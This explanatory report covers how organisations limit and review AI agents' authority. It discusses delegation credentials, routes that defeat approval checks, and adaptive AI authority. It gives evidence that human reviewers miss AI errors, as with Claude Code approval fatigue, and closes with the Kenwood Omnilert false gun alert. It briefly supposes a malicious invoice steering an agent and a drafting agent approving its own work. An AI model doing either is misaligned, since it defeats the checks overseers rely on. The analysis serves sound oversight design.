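An agent also has to prove whose authority it is using. Many agents act through the user's own login, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls impersonation. If a finance agent pays an invoice through a clerk's login, the payment is logged under the clerk's name. The paper recommends a credential that identifies both the clerk who delegated the authority and the agent that used it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three things an outside service should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and that the agent has permission for the action.

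OAuth, the standard that lets a person give an app access to data such as their calendar, covers only part of checking an agent's authority when it acts. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth relies on a person being present to consent and on one application contacting one service, but an agent may work overnight and pass tasks to other agents. Without changes to OAuth, the organisation must lend the agent the user's credential or give it a broad, long-lasting key, and both make it harder to establish who did what.

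Some newer designs use credentials that each holder can narrow but not widen. A clerk who may pay up to £1,000 might give a finance agent a credential for £500, and that agent might give an invoice agent one for £100 to a single supplier. If a malicious invoice led the invoice agent to attempt a £400 payment, the payment service would refuse it. Zhou and Zhang note that in some of these systems a language model may choose the limits from a description of the task. The cryptography stops anyone raising a limit later, but it doesn't ensure that the original limit was sensible.

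Authority also has to end when the clerk leaves. VERA, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, records who delegated to whom, and when one of those links is broken, it withdraws the access that depended on it. An agent shared by two departments stays available as long as either department has a valid link to it.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a delegation chain undermines the verification of every agent after it. For example, if the finance agent can't prove where its authority came from, the payment service can't trace the invoice agent's request to the clerk. The result is a proof, so it doesn't show how often such chains fail in practice. *AI Identity* adds that NIST and industry groups regard the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to adoption.

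None of these credentials would have stopped the letter with the wrong dose. The letter agent could hold a valid credential for writing letters, so the check also needs the output's label.

### Permission to pay and the power to pay

A check on an action works only if people can't make the action happen some other way. In *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, a framework published in August 2026, Wu, Wang and Zhang separate permission for an action from the power to cause it. They count every route to the action, including password resets, software updates and emergency overrides.

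Suppose a company requires both a clerk and the treasurer to approve each payment. An administrator has no permission to pay anyone, but she can reset both of their passwords, and the payment system requires only a password at login. She resets the clerk's password, logs in as the clerk and approves a payment, then does the same with the treasurer's account. The payment system records two approvals and sends the money.

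In the framework, a group has execution authority over an action if its members can cause it without a decision from anyone outside the group. A smallest sufficient group is one that loses this power if any member leaves. The company has two:

{clerk, treasurer} and {administrator}

The second group has one member, so the two-person rule protects the company no better than a one-person rule would. Adding a third approver would not help if the administrator could reset the third password too. The company has to change who controls the accounts instead.

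| Arrangement | Smallest sufficient groups | Fewest people needed |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator can reset both passwords | Clerk and treasurer; administrator alone | 1 |
| A different administrator for each account | Clerk and treasurer; clerk and treasurer's administrator; treasurer and clerk's administrator; both administrators | 2 |
| One administrator, but the treasurer also needs a physical key that the administrator can't replace | Clerk and treasurer; administrator and treasurer | 2 |

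Wu and colleagues analyse a similar case in which any two of three approvers can authorise a payment. Whoever controls credential recovery for all three accounts could take them over and authorise a payment alone. If the approvers have separate recovery arrangements and the payment also needs an independent final release, every route to payment in their model depends on several parties.

They also list four ways to defeat a check: changing its rule, supplying all the information it accepts, switching it off or going around it. A drafting agent that could mark its own work as approved would be using the second. Control of the records matters separately, because if the administrator can delete the entries for her password resets, an investigator will find two normal approvals and may blame the clerk and the treasurer.

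A company can deliberately give one person power over an account. Someone has to restore the treasurer's access if he loses his phone on payday, and involving a second administrator may cause a delay. The company could accept that delay for large payments and keep one administrator for small ones.

The framework comes from a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. All three authors work for Havenlon, a security company in Chengdu that funded the work. Their cases are constructed examples, though the authors also apply the method to Havenlon's own transaction-signing device. In their model, the normal route needs five separately controlled parts, but replacing the stored certificates reduces this to three. Publishing a weakness in one's own product makes the work more credible, but outsiders can't check the finding because the code and design documents aren't public. The method also covers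 only the routes an analyst thinks to list, so a forgotten recovery account would make the company look safer than it is.

### Adjusting an AI's authority over time

The rules so far change only when someone rewrites them. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, a paper dated June 2026, proposes adjusting an AI's authority at every decision. He tests the idea on investment, where the action carried out is a blend of two recommendations:

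*u* = α*u*(AI) + (1 − α)*u*(ref)

The second recommendation comes from an independently validated method. The AI's authority is α, a number between 0 and 1. If the AI recommends putting 60% of a fund into shares, the other method recommends 40%, and α is 0.25, the fund puts in 45%.

Before choosing α, the software updates its belief about the state of the market. It first predicts today's state from yesterday's belief, then combines the prediction with the AI's new evidence using Bayes' rule:

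*b*(*i*) = *q*(*i*)Π(*i*) / Σ *q*(*j*)Π(*j*)

Here Π(*i*) is the predicted probability of state *i*, *q*(*i*) is the probability the AI gives it, and *b*(*i*) is the updated belief. The sum in the denominator covers all states *j*.

Suppose yesterday the software put the chance of a calm market at 80% and a stressed one at 20%. A calm day is followed by another calm day 90% of the time, and a stressed day is followed by a calm one 30% of the time. The prediction for calm is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the prediction for stressed is 0.22. The AI's evidence gives calm 0.3 and stressed 0.7. Multiplying each prediction by the matching evidence gives 0.234 and 0.154, and dividing each by their total gives a belief of about 60% calm and 40% stressed.

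Dixon then calculates what he calls Belief-at-Risk, *H*(1 + *D*)*C*, where *H* is how uncertain the belief is, *D* is how far it has just moved, and *C* is the expected loss. If the loss is 1 unit in a calm market and 10 in a stressed one, Belief-at-Risk is about 2.0 for a steady 80–20 belief and about 4.9 after the update. The software chooses α by weighing the expected return against risk, the cost of intervening, the distance from the validated method, and a penalty for giving the AI authority while Belief-at-Risk is high.

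The update concerns only the market. A separate reliability score, based on past validation, covers the AI's record. An AI with an excellent record can therefore lose authority because the market has become harder to interpret.

Dixon tested the policy on simulated markets and on historical market data with stored AI outputs, which he altered to make them better or worse. He did not test it on live decisions in an organisation. In 500 simulated runs with an AI that failed, average annual growth was 5.6% under the policy and −2.5% when the AI had full control. With a consistently good AI, the policy earned less than the AI alone, 6.1% compared with 8.9%.

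He also compared the policy with five simpler rules. The policy scored highest in three of four settings, but a rule that pulled the AI's advice towards the validated method did better when the AI was persistently poor. The comparison favours the policy, because the score penalises giving the AI authority at risky times, which the policy is designed to avoid.

In the historical replay, the AI's authority rose from 0.26 to 0.76 as Dixon restored its evidence from a degraded version to the original, as he intended. The investment results were less encouraging, because the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon presents the replay as a test of how the policy behaves and does not claim that the investment strategy is best. Still, an organisation would want evidence that giving an AI more authority leads to better decisions.

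Blending also works only for amounts. A hospital can't send 26% of a discharge letter, so it would have to vary something else, such as the share of cases an agent handles alone. An agent's record on small refunds is weak evidence about how it will handle large ones, which attract more fraud. A company might decide to raise the agent's limit after finding 198 of 200 small refunds correct, but it should have people review a sample at the higher limit before the agent issues such refunds alone.

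### Actions outside the software

Even a correct check controls only the actions that pass through it. While the summary with the wrong dose is on hold, the receptionist can still read it on her screen and tell the patient over the phone to take 50 mg. She can also copy it into an email, where the label will not appear. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, police responded to an AI gun alert that school security staff had already cancelled.

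The hospital can hide unreviewed summaries from receptionists with little loss, since receptionists can't send them anyway, but it has to show a sepsis alert to the nurse who must respond to it. If she gives an antibiotic from the ward cupboard without an order, no software will stop her. The hospital may find out after the patient has had the drug, by comparing the drugs missing from the cupboard with the orders in its log.

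## Whether human review stops bad outputs

If a discharge summary lists 50 mg of a drug instead of 5 mg, the patient's safety depends on the reviewing physician noticing the mistake. The authority matrix can require her review, and the hospital's software can hold the summary until she has reviewed it, but neither ensures that she will catch the error. In recent studies, people rejected from about one in seven to about two in three wrong AI outputs, depending on the task.

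### How many errors get through

Suppose an office produces *N* outputs, a share *p* of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the wrong ones. The number of errors that get through is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

If the office produces 1,000 letters a week and 2% contain a serious error, a reviewer who catches 60% of the 20 bad letters stops 12 and lets 8 through. If output then doubles to 2,000 letters a week with the same software and reviewer, she has half as long for each letter. If her catch rate falls to 30% as a result, she still stops 12 bad letters a week, but the number that go out rises from 8 to 28.

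She stops 12 bad letters in both weeks, so a report that counted only the errors she caught would show no change. To get back to 8 missed letters, she would have to catch 80% of the bad ones while working twice as fast, or the software's error rate would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.6%.

### Physicians who check AI advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, at first unaided. After each answer, they saw an AI system's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

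The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% without the AI to 82.6% with it. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one physician did worse with the AI. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the gain may have come from looking at the question again.

In 48 of the decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these. When they judged that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, but when they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the cases with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the result complicates FDA's approach of letting a professional review the basis for a recommendation, because a physician can read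 the evidence conscientiously and be misled by it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians had access to sound recommendations, and the other half to recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

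The physicians who had sound advice on all six cases scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who had flawed advice on three of the cases scored 73.3%. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, a gap of about 14 points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 29 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

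Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI outputs, but an older experiment suggests it isn't enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

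People with less medical training also follow many wrong answers. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with ASHAs, India's community health workers. On straightforward questions, the ASHAs followed 84.7% of the correct answers and 58.7% of the incorrect ones.

These experiments included far more AI errors than a good system should make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a trial by the developers of the model it tested, reported AI errors in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 32 observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, 12 of them because the pathologist adopted a wrong prediction. Improving the software may therefore prevent more harm than training reviewers, although reviewers who almost never see an error may stop looking for one.

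A timely warning can help reviewers catch bad outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, which gave flawed advice in three. One group also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues. The traffic light probably works only as well as the models behind it, because a green light on a wrong recommendation could mislead a physician.

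### Child protection teams and bail judges

The best evidence that people can use AI advice well comes from a child protection agency in one US county. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could also consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The workers could ignore the score and kept full control of the decision.

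Children whose cases came with a score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose cases came without one. The teams investigated about the same share of families as before, so they had become better at choosing which families to investigate. They also did not simply follow the score. Their discussion notes suggest that, with the score, they did not have to search through a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. Black children with low scores were also investigated less often, with no clear increase in harm, although they made up only a small part of the sample.

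The trial compared people who had the algorithm with people who didn't, so it shows that the score improved human decisions. It did not directly test whether people improved on the algorithm's decisions, because Grimon and Mills could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide alone. They estimated how it would have performed alone and concluded that the teams probably did better.

Bail judges in another US city did worse than the algorithm they overruled. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied pretrial release decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The judges saw a risk score and a recommendation. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

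For each judge, the researchers estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants but chosen which ones. The share had to be the same, or a lenient judge would look careless. Actual misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than estimated. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random.

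The weaker judges did worse partly because they reacted to cases unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, they released fewer people for some time. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to use relevant facts it didn't have, such as drug use.

The bail study isn't a controlled experiment, and it differs from the child protection trial in too many ways for a comparison to show why one group did better. The social workers discussed each case in a team and had information the algorithm lacked. An organisation could borrow both features by asking anyone who overrides an output to name a fact the software lacked and, if the stakes are high, to discuss it with a colleague. This would not stop every bad override, but a bad feeling about someone would no longer be enough to justify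 one.

### What happens when approvals pile up

The people in these studies had a modest number of cases and some time to think, but a programmer who works with a coding agent may face hundreds of approval requests a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can request permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

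Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself. Users do reject proposals when there is something substantial to read, and they turned down 39% of the agent's work plans. To find out whether people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run.

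Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so the falling catch rate in the letters example is realistic. The testers had less reason to be careful than programmers working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support its decision to replace most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, an organisation that relies on an approval given after 50 others that day should have better evidence than the approval itself that the person checked the output.

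Reviewing finished code is slower, but it has the same problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before the developer merges it into the main code.

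The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests per developer to 44.3. The company's total volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, but the number of people reviewing code grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check on average.

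| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, with the baseline set at 100 | 100 | 310 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were 310 afterwards. The number with no human review rose from 11 to 99, or from 11% to 32% of the total. The number without a written human comment rose from about 61 to about 245. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

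Quality measures changed little. The company merged 85% of pull requests at the end of the period, compared with 91% before, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It may mean that automated review did much of the work human reviewers had done before, or that some of the earlier human review had achieved little.

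The finding is weaker evidence that the code was just as good. The merge rate could have stayed stable because reviewers were approving almost everything. Reverts happen only when someone notices a fault, and He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The share of reverts can also fall while their number rises. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew to 1.4 times their earlier level while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times.

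Other software projects also show signs of lighter review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers at 224 organisations wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, even when there was no trace of AI use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had written with AI in open-source projects had no review or comment from anyone else.

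### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

A person can approve an output with very little review, as an older case at the US health insurer Cigna shows. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica described software that flagged claims where the test or treatment didn't match the diagnoses the company accepted for it. Cigna's physicians then signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

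Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each, compared with 10,000 hours at two minutes each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, saying that the system sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures and that no one was refused care, since the review came after treatment. However, a patient could still receive the bill for that treatment.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed, ruling only on whether the allegations were legally sufficient, not on whether they were true. Licensed physicians were already signing Cigna's denials, so the requirement in California's SB 1120 to consider the individual patient matters more than its requirement for a licence.

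### Why a second reviewer may add little

An organisation that doubts its reviewers may add another. Suppose Marta reviews the 1,000 letters, stops 12 of the 20 bad ones and approves the other 988, including 8 bad ones. Joel would also catch 60% of bad letters on his own. If he reads the letters without knowing what Marta decided, and their mistakes are unrelated, he catches on average 4.8 of the 8 she missed, so 3.2 bad letters go out.

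Now suppose each letter reaches Joel marked "approved by Marta". He knows she is fairly careful, and only 0.8% of the letters she approves are bad, compared with 2% of all letters, so he has less reason to read each one closely. If his catch rate falls to 20%, he stops 1.6 of the 8 bad letters, and 6.4 go out. The office pays for two reviewers but is only slightly better protected than with Marta alone.

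Joel is behaving reasonably, like the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model. The office can avoid this by having both of them record a verdict before either sees the other's. This takes more time because Joel can no longer skim, so it makes sense to reserve it for letters that could do serious harm.

Hiding the verdicts doesn't make two reviewers fully independent. They may find the same errors hard to see, or rely on the same misleading evidence, as when a witness picks out a man whose photograph the software has already chosen. In Anthropic's test, which gives a rough measure of this, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers stopped 6 of those 116, but would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's.

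### When a score counts as the decision

Courts also have to decide whether a person's involvement makes a decision human. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions, such as explicit consent, require safeguards that include the chance to have a person intervene. A company might hope to avoid these rules by having an employee sign each decision.

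The EU Court of Justice limited that option in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that gives lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A person who had been refused a loan by a bank asked SCHUFA for information about their score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the bank's final step counted, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision to explain and the bank might not be able to explain the score. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the Court gave weight to the real authority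 SCHUFA exercised through the score.

The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. Its staff may be copying the score, or they may have examined every file and agreed with the score 95 times. To tell the difference, a court has to ask what the staff looked at and whether they could have decided otherwise. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had taken this approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated. It found that human involvement in the deactivations was little more than symbolic.

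A later ruling makes such scores easier to challenge. In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria and a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used on her data, and that a mathematical formula alone was not enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

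### Measuring whether review is real

Zheng and colleagues consider an approval substantive only if the person giving it can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation in practice. Even when these conditions are met, an organisation still needs to know whether real review takes place.

The most direct test is to plant errors, as Anthropic's vendor did, and count how many the reviewers catch. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and reviewers who know about the test may be unusually careful. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. The organisation should also count the good outputs she rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch every planted error. It must also remove any planted errors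 she misses before they reach a patient or customer.

The time a reviewer spends on each item is easy to record. A very short time is hard to explain away, but a long one proves less because the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. Averages can also hide a problem. A reviewer who approves 90 files in one second each and spends five minutes on each of the other 10 averages about 31 seconds per file. That may be sensible if the 10 were the risky ones, so the organisation should look at how review times vary with the stakes.

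The override rate is the measure most likely to mislead. Here are two reviewers of the same 1,000 letters, 20 of them bad:

| How the reviewer works | Letters rejected | Bad letters among them | Bad letters sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each letter and catches 60% of the bad ones | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Rejects one letter in twenty at random | 50 | 1 | 19 |

A target for overrides would reward the reviewer who rejects letters at random, because he has four times the override rate even though he stops almost no bad letters. Reviewers acting in good faith can also intervene in the wrong cases, as the bail judges did. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. An override rate is useful mainly when the organisation also checks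 a sample of overrides and approvals to see which were right.

The power to stop an output is harder to measure. A job description may grant it even though managers quietly reverse every rejection, or staff learn that rejecting outputs makes them unpopular. The organisation can track what happened to a sample of rejected outputs. Finding no reversals would be encouraging, but it could also mean that reviewers reject an output only when they know their manager will agree. Interviews would help here, as they did with the loan officers who had to defend decisions they couldn't change.

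All of these figures can change after the first few months. Darapaneni and colleagues mention a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Where possible, the organisation should also track the harm that review is meant to prevent, using records the reviewers don't control. Grimon and Mills used hospital admissions, and learned more from them than they could have from any count of how often social workers agreed with the score.

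### The case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies cause harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the promise that officials will catch its mistakes. When officials miss them, they take the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

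Green had tested the idea in a 2019 experiment with Yiling Chen, in which participants predicted how defendants would behave before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than those who didn't, but did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The advice also affected Black and white high-risk defendants differently.

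Green would make the agency justify its plan before it adopts an algorithm, instead of relying on individual officials. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a democratic say in whether the plan goes ahead.

The child protection trial is the strongest evidence against his claim about what people can do. Grimon and Mills present it as the first comprehensive field experiment in social policy to show that human oversight of algorithms can make decisions both better and fairer. Some of the bail judges also did well. An agency could in principle let only people with good records override the algorithm, but it would need those records first, because the better judges were similar to the others in experience and political views.

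Darapaneni and colleagues treat oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. On that view, the failures in these studies are reasons to give reviewers fewer cases, better information and real power, rather than to give up on them. This is a fair reply where the organisation will pay for those things, but it is less convincing when an agency bought the software because it couldn't afford the staff.

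Approval before launch, as Green proposes, can stop a bad system, but a good system can still make mistakes in individual cases. If a claimant's supplement stops because the software confused her with someone else, she still needs an official who can reopen her file.

His demand for evidence is still sound despite these objections, and the child protection trial provides the kind he asks for. Few agencies can run a trial that large, but most could plant errors for a month and count how many their reviewers catch. In the invented income-supplement system, officers spent 960 hours a month checking every case the software marked as certain, and 48 of those cases were wrong. If the officers caught 60% of planted errors, the department could expect them to protect about 29 households a month. If they caught 30%, they would protect about 14, or one for every 70 hours or so of checking, and the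 department might help more people by spending some of that time on fast appeals.

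## When alerts and leads are treated as decisions

Reviewers can catch an error and still fail to prevent harm. On 20 October 2025, three safety officials cancelled a false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Armed police arrived seventeen minutes later and handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been holding a bag of Doritos.

The county's schools use Omnilert, software that sends an alert when it detects a possible gun in security camera images. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the Department of School Safety examine each alert. They notify the police if they validate it, and nobody takes further action if they cancel it. Principals and some other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes". A new alert is therefore a lead-only output,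 and a principal has no part in deciding whether the police should act on it.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Most of the times below come from the school system's statement. The 6:30 and 7:21 entries come from IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four*, which covers the lawsuit Allen and three friends filed on 17 November 2026.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
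| About 6:30 p.m. | Allen and his friends wait outside the school for a ride home from football practice |
| 7:04 | Omnilert sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 | Three officials review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
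| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The officials who cancelled the alert were the executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police sergeant who works with the schools. The students allege that the alert had a confidence rating of 90% and that Omnilert's monitoring staff had approved it before sending it on, but the three officials recognised the object as a bag of crisps.

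Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later investigated. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, the office found that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The students allege that she then sent a screenshot to the school resource officer, who forwarded it to the police.

At least six police cars came, and the officers found no gun. The students say the officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched all four of them. According to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for*, the police detained all four but searched only one.

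Accounts also differ on what set off the alert. Omnilert blamed the lighting and other problems with the image. The Inspector General concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand. Allen said the picture the police showed him looked like a bag of chips.

### Who went beyond their role

The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, asked in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for* whether the principal had the authority to override the cancellation. "Override" implies that she knew about the cancellation, but the Inspector General reported that she noticed it only after the police told her they had cleared the school grounds.

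Under the procedure that the school system described, the principal could not report an alert to the police if, as far as she knew, nobody had validated it, because the decision to notify them belonged to the Department of School Safety. But the school system published that description eight days after the incident. Telling a principal that she receives alerts "for awareness" also doesn't tell her what to do if she believes she is looking at a gun. Anyone who saw a student with a gun in the corridor would call the police immediately, and seeing an enlarged image on a phone can feel much the same.

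She may not have thought she was asking for an armed response. The students' complaint quotes a message she sent to the school resource officer afterwards, laughing and thanking him "for checking". If she only wanted him to look into it, her request changed when he passed it on. He called the precinct because it was after school hours, and the officers who came were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Like the rewritten discharge letter with the wrong dose, the alert had lost the label showing its review status.

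The school resource officer had the power to call other police officers, but he made a mistake by doing so without finding out whether School Safety had validated the alert. The officers who arrived had the power to investigate a report of an armed person, but the students dispute that this justified handcuffing and searching them. Their lawyers say the officers had a picture of Allen holding the bag and failed to examine it before drawing their guns. An officer driving to a reported gun has little time to study a photograph, so it would be safer for the dispatcher to check the alert's status before sending anyone.

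### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The review itself worked well. Three people looked at the image, reached the right answer within two minutes and recorded it. Public Justice (2025), a legal advocacy group, noted that School Safety followed the protocol by not contacting the police.

However, the cancellation blocked only one route to an armed response. A principal and a school resource officer could together cause one by phone, without a decision from School Safety. Wu and colleagues' advice to list every route to an action would have applied here, although they wrote their framework for software.

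Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The same people received the cancellation in a separate text message. The Inspector General found that someone enlarging the image on a phone could miss the cancellation. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, though it isn't clear whether she did so before or after reporting the alert.

Engel asked why none of the ten police recipients stopped the response. They probably had no reason to connect the cancelled alert with a call 11 minutes later about a suspicious person, which may not have mentioned Omnilert. A cancelled alert requires nothing of its recipients. If 15 people each get a message for awareness, none of them is responsible for noticing that someone has acted on it.

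According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking*, the Inspector General found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved. A safety manager who learned of the call at 7:20 might have known that the alert was false but had no established way to recall the officers.

In a CNN report republished in AI Incident Database's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun by school's AI* (2025), Omnilert said the process "functioned as intended". After the students sued, the company told WMAR-2 News that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". At Kenwood the alert stayed cancelled in Omnilert's records, but the principal could still open the original more than ten minutes later. The students allege that the district set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's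 staff approved an alert. If so, the district chose to send people an urgent picture before its own reviewers had looked at it.

That choice matters because fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts the school system has had since 2023 required a call to the police. At that rate, passing on 1,000 alerts without review would lead to more than 990 unnecessary calls. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* describes the other 99% as false positives, but some may have been correct alerts that needed no response, such as one about a police officer's holstered gun.

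The strongest reason for sending alerts to principals early is that a real gunman can kill people in the two minutes a review takes. The school could therefore authorise the principal to take steps that do little harm if the alert is false, such as locking the doors or moving students indoors. Only School Safety could send armed officers because of a camera image alone. A principal who had seen a gun herself, or heard shots, could still call the police, since she would no longer be relying on the alert.

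### What the school system changed

The school system announced that administrators with concerns about an alert would speak directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. It added reminders about alerts to its annual safety training, and the police department said it would remind school resource officers of the after-hours procedure.

The Inspector General recommended more:

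- a review of how many people receive alerts
- use of the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format
- training twice a year for senior school staff and the police

The school system said it would adopt these recommendations and that it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025. School officials told investigators that principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but they had no attendance records to prove it.

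Training alone is a weak remedy because the principal's mistake was partly due to what her phone showed. If a cancelled alert opened with the word "cancelled" across the picture, she would not have needed to remember a procedure or notice a second message. The app could do this, but a common format helps only if it shows the image with its current status. The police could also require the dispatcher to look up any Omnilert alert before sending officers. At Kenwood, the cancellation had been on record for 15 minutes when the dispatch went out.

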